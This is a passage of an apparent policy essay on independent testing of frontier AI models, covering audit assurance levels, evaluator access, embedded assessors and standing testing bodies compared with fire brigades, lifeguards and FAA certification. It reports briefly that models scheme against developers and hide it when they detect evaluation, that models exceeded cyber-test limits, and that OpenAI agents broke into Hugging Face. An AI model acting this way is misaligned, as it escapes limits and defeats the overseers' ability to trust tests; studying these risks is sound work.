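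An outside tester needs to interview a company's staff as well as read its documents, because staff know where actual decisions differ from the written process. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Without interviews, a tester may not know which records to ask for.

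Outside testers need secure premises because a developer that expects leaks will hold back its most sensitive material, and the tester may never learn what was missing. Secure premises also protect bystanders. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of cyber tests, some of which use lowered safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean rooms" from company mergers, where a separate team examines confidential data in isolation. A test environment can also hide the tester's questions from the developer, so the developer can't train the model to pass. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

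Even a tester with all of this can be falsely reassured if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In a 2025 study of scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often became more aware of being evaluated. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* explains that this awareness can suppress visible scheming without changing the model's aims. The researchers relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so a tester who cannot read it may miss the problem.

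### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. They have some interest in promoting audits, since several of them work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. But their scale also shows how little a light audit can prove.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss |
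|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability in this system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Months or longer | Some access to model internals, test logs, safety documents and computing records; interviews across several teams | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
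| 3: high | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

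A high audit level means that the audit was thorough, but the auditor may still conclude that the company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

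At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has, and a few recent assessments reached level 1. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if developers and funders invested heavily.

The American government's voluntary window of up to 30 days for tests before release is long enough for a short level 1 audit, but a level 2 audit takes months. To finish one without delaying the launch, an auditor would have to start while the developer was still training the model, or audit the company regularly and do a shorter review of each new model.

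### Access in 2025 and 2026

Selected outside testers gained more access to models over these two years, but developers mostly set the terms. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as launch candidates. It gave SecureBio only four working days with a later model. For a report in May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their chains of thought. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the report.

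The next month METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought, which is most of the technical access that level 1 requires. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post, so a tester with good access may still not be free to publish.

METR got much deeper access at Anthropic between August and October, when it studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR still did not have unrestricted access to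 the company's systems or unreleased models.

METR's findings were less reassuring than Anthropic's own report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can correct a developer, but weaker evidence that they can do so in time, since METR published the review almost four months after 15 July.

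Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, though METR could say so. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. That is a reasonable concern about publication, but it does not rule out letting a regulator read the full version.

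### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders far more access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said that "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged "employee-like access".

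Both companies also said that evaluators should have editorial independence, but they soon began to argue over the details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One measure under discussion would have employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew could decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

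Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator before settling what the firm could see or how it would report. OpenAI has published more of its terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors on 16 November, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main conditions:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
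- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. A longer study planned for early 2027 would cover how test results affect release decisions.
- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

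Critics argue that this falls well short of the pledge. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not already approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

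OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this area of work at OpenAI, says the assessors will see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. An employee can ask a colleague a question without prior approval, and may come across a problem in someone else's project. But the assessors will see training data and unreleased models over weeks or months, which brings the programme closer to level 2 than most earlier work. The narrow scope of each assessment is a bigger weakness, because all four reports could be accurate and favourable while a serious problem went unnoticed elsewhere in the company.

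### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to speak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak believes the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

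KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property. The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, warning that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* contains OpenAI's full reply. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. Many employers do the same, but this prevents outsiders from testing the accusation.

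Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November agreement is evidence against that, but its scope is narrow, so the fear may still be partly justified.

OpenAI's new list of approved employees tells staff who may talk to an assessor, which might protect them from losing their jobs over a conversation they thought was part of their work. But the company writes the list, and the person with the most worrying information may not be on it. A protected channel for whistleblowers, which Brundage and colleagues recommend at the highest levels of assurance, would give that person another way to reach the assessor.

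### The capacity of public institutes

A government institute can operate without developers' fees, but it still needs money, skilled staff and access. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for at most ten level 2 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, leaving nothing for designing new tests. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September alone. CAISI may work more cheaply than a private auditor by borrowing people and secure facilities from other agencies, but it could not examine every major model in depth on this budget.

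Its methods may also be falling behind. The Associated Press reports that the government's capacity to check AI systems independently has not kept pace with their abilities. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, told the news agency that nobody has a standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking might miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Partnerships with companies fill some of the gap. One produced DualChem, a chemistry test on which the best models were about 67% accurate, according to FedScoop. But a set of questions reveals little about how an agent behaves during a long task.

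Outsiders have few ways to judge the centre's work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of the voluntary reviews or say who took part. Altman called the review of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "productive", but a developer might also describe a review that was too easy that way.

The British institute has about eight times as much money as its American counterpart, but its access to American models has become less secure. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back their next models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them.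 The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before release, so it still has some access. But if such requests become routine, it will have to wait for the American tests to finish and may have little time left before launch.

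## Fire services and lifeguards: the case for a standing role

CAISI and the British institute are early, partial attempts at a standing body for testing AI. For older dangers such as fire and drowning, many societies have gone further and given a few people the permanent job of helping, even though anyone nearby could help. Their reasons make up much of the case for a standing testing body.

### Why beaches have lifeguards

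Robert Goodin's *Fellow Countrymen* (1988), which is mainly about why people owe more to fellow citizens than to foreigners, relies on the example of a lifeguard. Everyone has a general duty to save a drowning swimmer if they can. That duty falls on one person if nobody else is on the beach, but when hundreds are there and nobody is clearly the closest or the strongest swimmer, they may all rush in, get in one another's way and cause several drownings instead of one. Appointing a lifeguard turns the general duty into one person's special duty.

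On Goodin's account, being a strong swimmer is a good reason to appoint someone as a lifeguard, but the lifeguard's special responsibility comes entirely from the appointment. The rescue is still the lifeguard's job even if a better swimmer is sunbathing nearby. Least-cost assignment, by contrast, gives each test to the best-placed party. Goodin would compare candidates when making the appointment and then, except in cases of gross incompetence, leave the rescue to the person appointed.

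Goodin also argues that people can follow only so many cases at once. Hospital patients do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor divides their time equally among all the patients. A testing body could likewise assign a team to follow each developer's models for years, although a team that knows a developer that well may become less willing to criticise it.

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller argues that when no one has been given the job of rescuer, bystanders hold the duty together and must share it fairly. If one of them tries to organise a rescue and the rest refuse, that person has a strong reason to act alone but no duty of justice to do so. The person in danger then has a claim on a group that may do nothing. Miller thinks that where people often need rescuing, the duty should go to paid professionals. *Rescuing the duty to rescue*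 (Rulli and Millum, 2014) adds that taxes spread the cost of a fire department across the community, so a demanding rescue doesn't ruin whoever happens to be nearby.

Goodin observes that if everyone at the seaside wants to bathe without having to rescue others, they have a duty to appoint a lifeguard. By the same reasoning, developers that don't want to test their rivals' models, as Musk proposes they should, ought to support a body that would.

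### The bystander experiment

The people on Goodin's beach are too eager to help. A more familiar worry is that everyone waits for someone else to act. Darley and Latané tested this on 72 students in New York in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with recordings that seemed to be other students. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures and later appeared to have one. The students couldn't tell what any other listener was doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and get help.

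| People the student believed were listening | Students | Got help before the victim's voice cut out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The victim was more likely to get help than the last row suggests. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of going for help and act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. The main disadvantage of the larger group was delay. After 45 seconds the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone listener and none from a group of five.

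The students who did nothing were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do. Appointing someone to respond might end that kind of indecision, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers told students that the experimenter was not listening so that nobody would seem to be in charge.

Later research gives more reason to expect bystanders to help. The experiment was a response to newspaper reports that 38 witnesses had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. In 2007 the psychologists Manning, Levine and Collins found that the evidence did not support the story, and Barleben and O’Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, write only that neighbours "were thought to have heard" her cries. A 2011 review by Fischer and colleagues confirmed that people tend to help less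 when others are present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020 Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine in ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

AI companies also differ from the strangers in separate rooms in the bystander studies because they have months to prepare and can ask one another who is testing what. The studies therefore offer only modest support for a standing body, and the history of an actual emergency service is more useful.

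### How London got a public fire brigade

After the Great Fire of 1666, London's new fire insurance companies hired Thames boatmen to put out fires. The companies ordered these crews to attend every fire, since any fire could spread to a house they insured. London Fire Brigade's *Early fire brigades* finds little evidence for the popular story that the crews let uninsured houses burn. However, the crews carried no ladders, because the companies stood to lose money only on property, not on lives. From 1828 a charity provided escape ladders instead. In 1833 ten companies merged their crews to save money.

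A law of 1774 also required London parishes to keep fire engines. According to Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, many of these were no larger than garden engines, and the minister T. G. Baring said that parishes relied heavily on the insurers' brigade. The insurance companies had no legal duty to fight fires, as the parishes did.

In June 1861 a fire broke out in a warehouse on Tooley Street, near London Bridge. It burned for two weeks and killed the head of London's fire brigade. A month later, according to Hansard, the MP Thomson Hankey told the House of Commons that the brigade had about 108 men and 16 engines. He estimated that the fire had cost insurers £1 million, nearly three times what they collected in London premiums each year. People who bought insurance were also paying for the brigade to protect those who didn't.

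Hankey doubted that insurers had much reason to prevent fires in the long run, because they could double their premiums if the number of fires doubled. The same doubt applies to Weil's plan for AI insurance if insurers can pass their losses on to developers. Hankey also thought the brigade had delayed reform, because it was good enough to keep public attention off the missing law. Critics of voluntary AI testing fear that it could delay reform in a similar way.

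The next year the insurers told the government that they intended to give up the brigade. Its annual cost had risen from £8,000 to about £25,000, and they thought they might do better to close it and raise premiums if necessary. Ministers then had to find someone else to run and pay for it. The Metropolitan Board of Works, which managed London's sewers and other public works, was willing to take charge but, as the Home Secretary told MPs in 1864 (Hansard again), would not let the whole cost fall on local ratepayers. The *Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act 1865* therefore divided it:

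- Insurers paid £35 a year for every £1 million of property they insured in London.
- The Treasury paid up to £10,000 a year, partly because the brigade would protect government buildings.
- Ratepayers paid up to a halfpenny for each pound of their property's annual value.

The government planned to spend £50,000 a year. Ayrton, an MP, estimated that insurers would pay no more than £10,000 of this, which would save them £15,000 and leave ratepayers to pay about £30,000. But the insurers' levy grew with the value of insured property, and *Fire Insurance in London*, a newspaper report, puts it at almost £37,000 for 1909, more than the insurers had paid to run the whole brigade.

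The public brigade began work in 1866. By 1876 it had grown from 130 officers and men to 396, and from 17 stations to 49, according to figures Sir James Hogg gave for the Board of Works (Hansard, March 1876). Serious fires fell from 326 in 1866 to 163 in 1875, or from 25% to 11% of all fires. Public control may not explain the whole decline, since the brigade had also nearly tripled its steam engines, and the figures came from its own chief officer.

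Another MP, Ritchie, told the House how short of staff the brigade was. Its chief had first asked for 575 people, but the Home Office would not allow more than £50,000, which paid for 350. Only 164 men were available on a typical night, slightly fewer than the insurers and parishes had provided between them. One fireman reported a shift of more than 39 hours. Hogg replied that the board could do no more with a halfpenny rate. The 1865 Act had ended the insurers' power to close the brigade, but it had also capped how much money the new brigade could raise. A testing body can likewise be too small for its work, as CAISI is with its $10 million budget.

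### The argument for a standing testing body

Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Several parties have a reason to test a model for dangers, and each may leave the work to another.
2. If one body has the job, everyone knows whom to call and who has to act.
3. Testing skills need practice, and a body that tests every leading model gets more varied practice than any developer.
4. Demand for tests comes in bursts, and a permanent body can keep people in reserve.
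5. A body that serves the whole public can treat all developers, and everyone at risk, alike.

If these premises are true, a society has good reason to appoint a standing body, just as it appoints lifeguards and firefighters.

The first premise is weakest for a large developer's own model, because the developer is already the obvious party to test it, like the only person on the beach. It is stronger where no competent party is responsible, as when a small company without biologists publishes a model's weights. Meta was not part of the testing agreements in May, which left a similar gap in outside testing.

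London's history supports the premise about equal treatment. The fire insurers put most of their stations near valuable insured property in the City, and residential districts such as Belgravia had little protection. Similarly, outside testers of AI test the models that developers give them access to. A standing body could correct this only if it had the right to test models whose developers objected.

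The value of a reserve depends on how often busy periods coincide. Suppose five developers each need four testers in the month before a launch and one in other months. If each hired enough testers for its own launches, they would employ 20 in total. A shared body could handle two launches at once with 11, eight for the two busy developers and three for the others. But if all five launched together, it would also need 20. Competitors' launches sometimes coincide, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did on 22 September. Fires in London also coincided. Ritchie told MPs that one large fire had occupied 120 firemen while other fires and duties required another 177.

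### When a standing body is cheaper

Suppose a standing body costs 30 a year to keep open and 1 for each test, while separate testers cost 3 per test because each has to prepare from scratch. For *n* tests a year, the standing body costs 30 + *n* and separate testing costs 3*n*. The standing body is cheaper when 30 + *n* < 3*n*, or more than 15 tests a year.

| Tests a year | Standing body | Separate testing |
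|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 15 | 45 | 45 |
| 40 | 70 | 120 |

Emergency services also have high costs that depend little on how often people call them, because crews have to be on duty even when there is no emergency. In London Fire Brigade's *LFC Budget 2026-27* (2026), frontline and fixed costs make up 83% of spending.

The figure of 15 is sensitive to the assumptions. If the body knew the models less well and each test cost it 2 instead of 1, it would need to run more than 30 tests a year to be cheaper. The figure also holds only if the body's tests replace the separate ones, and developers may keep running theirs because they need many of the same tests to guide training. At 15 tests a year, society would then pay 90 instead of 45. The extra 45 would be worthwhile only if the body caught hazards that developers would have missed and whose expected cost was more than 45. That is easy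 to imagine for severe hazards, but the justification for the body would then be better detection, not savings.

### Where the comparison fails

Most fires start by accident and usually hurt the building's owner, whereas a developer builds its model deliberately and hopes to profit from it. This difference matters more for who should pay than for who should test. In 1865 Ayrton objected that the insurers' levy charged dangerous property at the same rate as safe property, and preferred a percentage of premiums, which rise with the risk. An AI levy could likewise charge more for more capable models.

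MPs also considered charging people whose property caught fire, as Manchester did. Baring argued that this would be harsh and would tempt people to hide a fire while they tried to put it out themselves. A testing body could avoid creating a similar temptation by charging developers for each model, whatever the result, rather than for each hazard it found.

A more serious difference is that a tester depends on the developer for access to the model, while a fire crew can usually see the fire and doesn't need help from whoever started it. Fire crews have sometimes depended on others too. Ritchie described a house fire in Kensington in about 1874 where the engines arrived early but waited three-quarters of an hour for the turncock, the man who could turn on the water. The fire destroyed many valuable pictures. A well-staffed testing body without a legal right of access could face a similar wait.

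Firefighters mostly respond to dangers that have already appeared, while a safety test should find dangers before anyone is exposed to them.

### Is building inspection a closer comparison?

A safety test has more in common with a building inspection than with firefighting or lifeguarding, in timing and incentives. A construction company chooses to build, expects to profit and controls the site. Inspectors visit before people move in, and they can look at the foundations before concrete covers them. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to start testing during training and finish before release.

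In England, builders can choose between the local council's inspectors and private ones for most projects. The rules for tall residential blocks became stricter after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Since October 2023, builders of such blocks have had to use a national regulator, whose approval they need before construction begins and again before residents move in. The Grenfell inquiry's final report, published in 2024, warned that private inspectors' commercial interest in keeping clients conflicted with their duty to the public. The Gujarat trial found the same problem with pollution auditors. But the inspectors responsible for Grenfell's refurbishment worked for the local council, so public employment does not guarantee a good inspection.

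Building inspectors check work against a code that reflects long experience of how buildings burn and collapse, while nobody has a comparable code for AI models. A finished building also stays much as the inspector saw it, whereas a developer may change a model's filters or tools within days. A pass from an AI tester therefore deserves less confidence than a pass from a building inspector, although building inspection is a good guide to the powers a testing body needs.

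The fire service is still the better comparison for urgent incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it mattered who could respond that day. A single body could handle both inspections and emergencies, as many fire services do, but it would need enough staff to keep inspecting during an emergency.

### Could a standing body make others careless?

Goodin acknowledges that appointing someone to a job may excuse others too easily. Onlookers might watch a lifeguard botch a rescue without helping because they think it isn't their place. London's parishes seem to have left firefighting to the insurers' brigade in the same way, although they might have neglected their engines even without it.

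A little evidence points the other way. In one version of their experiment, Darley and Latané told students that the other listener was an undergraduate preparing for medical school who sometimes worked on emergency wards. If people readily defer to someone with more relevant experience, this should have made the students less likely to help, but all five went for help in time. Five people are far too few to settle the matter, and the supposed listener was neither a qualified doctor nor on duty.

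A standing body could have a stronger effect on developers than this stranger had on students, because developers save money by testing less. A company might cut its own tests and, if something went wrong, say that the government had approved the model. Under a principle from Rulli and Millum, firefighters have a more demanding duty at a fire than other people do, but everyone else keeps the ordinary duty to help when it is easy. By the same reasoning, developers should still have to test their own models and give the results to the body, which would check them and run further tests.

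An appointment can also be too narrow. NHSEB, the American high school ethics competition, uses the case of a lifeguard named Lopez, who left the area he was guarding to save a swimmer outside it. Another lifeguard had taken over his post, but his employer fired him anyway. It defended the firing by citing liability, though it later agreed to take him back. A testing body whose remit covers only hacking, as the threshold in Executive Order 14409 does, might similarly discourage its staff from pursuing signs of biological danger.

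Goodin proposes filling such gaps with a back-up duty. If a hospital admits a patient but forgets to assign a doctor, all its doctors become responsible for the patient. If AI testers shared a back-up duty, they could again end up waiting for each other to act, so it would be safer for a law to name one default tester for any model or hazard that nobody else covers.

### What the body owes to people it fails

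Weinrib explains that the common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. In *The Duties of Care of Emergency Service Providers*, Bagshaw asks how far this rule should also protect publicly funded emergency services from liability, for example when a fire officer carelessly chooses a bad way to free a passenger trapped in a bus door. Writing in the late 1990s, Bagshaw saw strong policy reasons for giving these services wider duties to the people who need them.

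English courts have been cautious about holding emergency services liable. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a fire brigade does not owe a building's owner a duty of care merely because it comes to fight the fire. But Hampshire's council had to pay damages because a fire officer had ordered the sprinklers off, which made the fire worse. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the same court held an ambulance service liable for arriving unreasonably late after it had accepted a call for a particular patient.

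If English courts treated a testing body the same way, people harmed by a hazard it missed would probably have no claim against it, because it would only have failed to protect them. People would have a stronger claim if the body's own test had let an agent attack them, as could have happened in AISI's July incident. A hospital that used a model after the body specifically assured it that the model was safe might be in a position closer to the ambulance patient's.

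If the body had to pay for everything it misses, one catastrophe could cost far more than its budget, and the fear of claims might lead it to object to harmless models. But a body that never has to pay has less reason to be careful, and the victims may get nothing if the developer is bankrupt.

A less demanding requirement would be for the body to explain its failures. It could publish each serious miss and let outsiders investigate. Goodin thinks a community should replace an incompetent lifeguard, but should normally make that decision outside an emergency. To replace a testing body in the same way, the public would need a record of what it had missed, and the secrecy around the American reviews would make one hard to compile.

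## A standing body for AI: government agency or industry-funded authority

In the summer of 2026 the heads of the three leading American AI developers each called for a standing body to oversee the most powerful models, but they disagreed about its form. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted one like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred one like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured an international body.

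### Amodei's agency

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares powerful AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed. Under his proposal, models above a threshold of training computation would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

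Amodei leaves open who would run the tests. It could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The main feature he borrows from the FAA is the power to stop a launch.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would limit that power. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if a developer skipped the required evaluation, chose an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, or make it go to court for every penalty.

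A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting by October would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge to halt a model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Only a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, would be grounds for a halt. The FAA, by contrast, must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, so the airliner stays grounded while its safety is in doubt. Under the draft bill, a model could be released despite such doubts unless the government convinced the judge.

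On 30 November Amodei outlined broader legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe. It has five parts:

1. Developers would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
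3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor.
5. The government could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose abilities had outrun its safeguards.

The November plan goes further than a power over release because it also covers models that only a company's own staff use. Amodei still opposes a general pause. InfoCom reports that Anthropic intends to try its own waiting period, but for only 14 days. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which may explain why the period is so short and is a reason for a rule that binds every company.

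### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis set out the alternative on 14 July, while he was running Google DeepMind, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In August he stepped down from running Google's AI efforts, and he is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Under his plan the United States would set up a standards body, funded mostly by AI companies because the work needs expensive experts and a lot of computing. The body would write the tests and choose the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class". It would run national security tests with federal agencies and the government's National Laboratories. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret.

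In the first phase, developers would voluntarily hand over their models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The requirement would cover foreign models and models with published weights, but less capable models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew.

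The essay asks for a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted independent members to hold a majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

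The second phase of this plan would be stricter than Anthropic's draft bill, since a model would stay off the market until it passed. But Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests worked well enough to become mandatory. If the companies had a say, they could stay in the voluntary phase as long as they liked. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he also doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. It could threaten to shut them out of the American market, but that means little to a company that lets anyone download its model for free.

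### Altman's international forum

Altman argued in the Financial Times for a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls this an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The comparison suggests that Altman's forum would sit above a national body rather than replace it. The IAEA publishes safety standards and checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, but national regulators license the power stations. Someone in each country would still have to test the models. Altman publicly supported Hassabis's plan, so he evidently did not see it as a rival to his own.

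### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA itself uses a mixed arrangement. A new airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets them. The manufacturer then does most of the analysis and testing, and the FAA checks the results. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals.

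The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so federal law lets it delegate checks to people outside the agency, many of whom work for the manufacturer. In the older form of delegation, the FAA appoints individual engineers, who deal directly with the agency. Under a 2005 rule, a large manufacturer can instead run an authorised unit and manage the people in it. When Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

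### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated a 1960s design. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Several official inquiries looked at how the aircraft had passed. A joint review by American and foreign aviation authorities, published in October 2019, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the engineers acting for the FAA.

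The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without submitting certification documents to the FAA that detailed the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not.

The longest account came from the transportation committee of the House of Representatives in September 2020. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the session and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived potential undue pressure,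 and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound overall and that the FAA could not do its job without delegates, though other inquiries condemned delegation. Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of the manufacturer's unit that does delegated work, and it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the related safety assessments. It can also fine managers who interfere with the unit's members.

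The lesson for AI is more about sharing information than about who has the expertise. Boeing employees knew that a slow response to MCAS could be disastrous, but the FAA's certification engineers didn't. An AI agency that let developers' staff run its tests would therefore have to protect those staff from their managers and let them contact the agency directly. It should also do the testing for new and poorly understood hazards itself. That would leave much less to delegate than in aviation, because so much about each new model is unfamiliar.

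### How FINRA polices brokers

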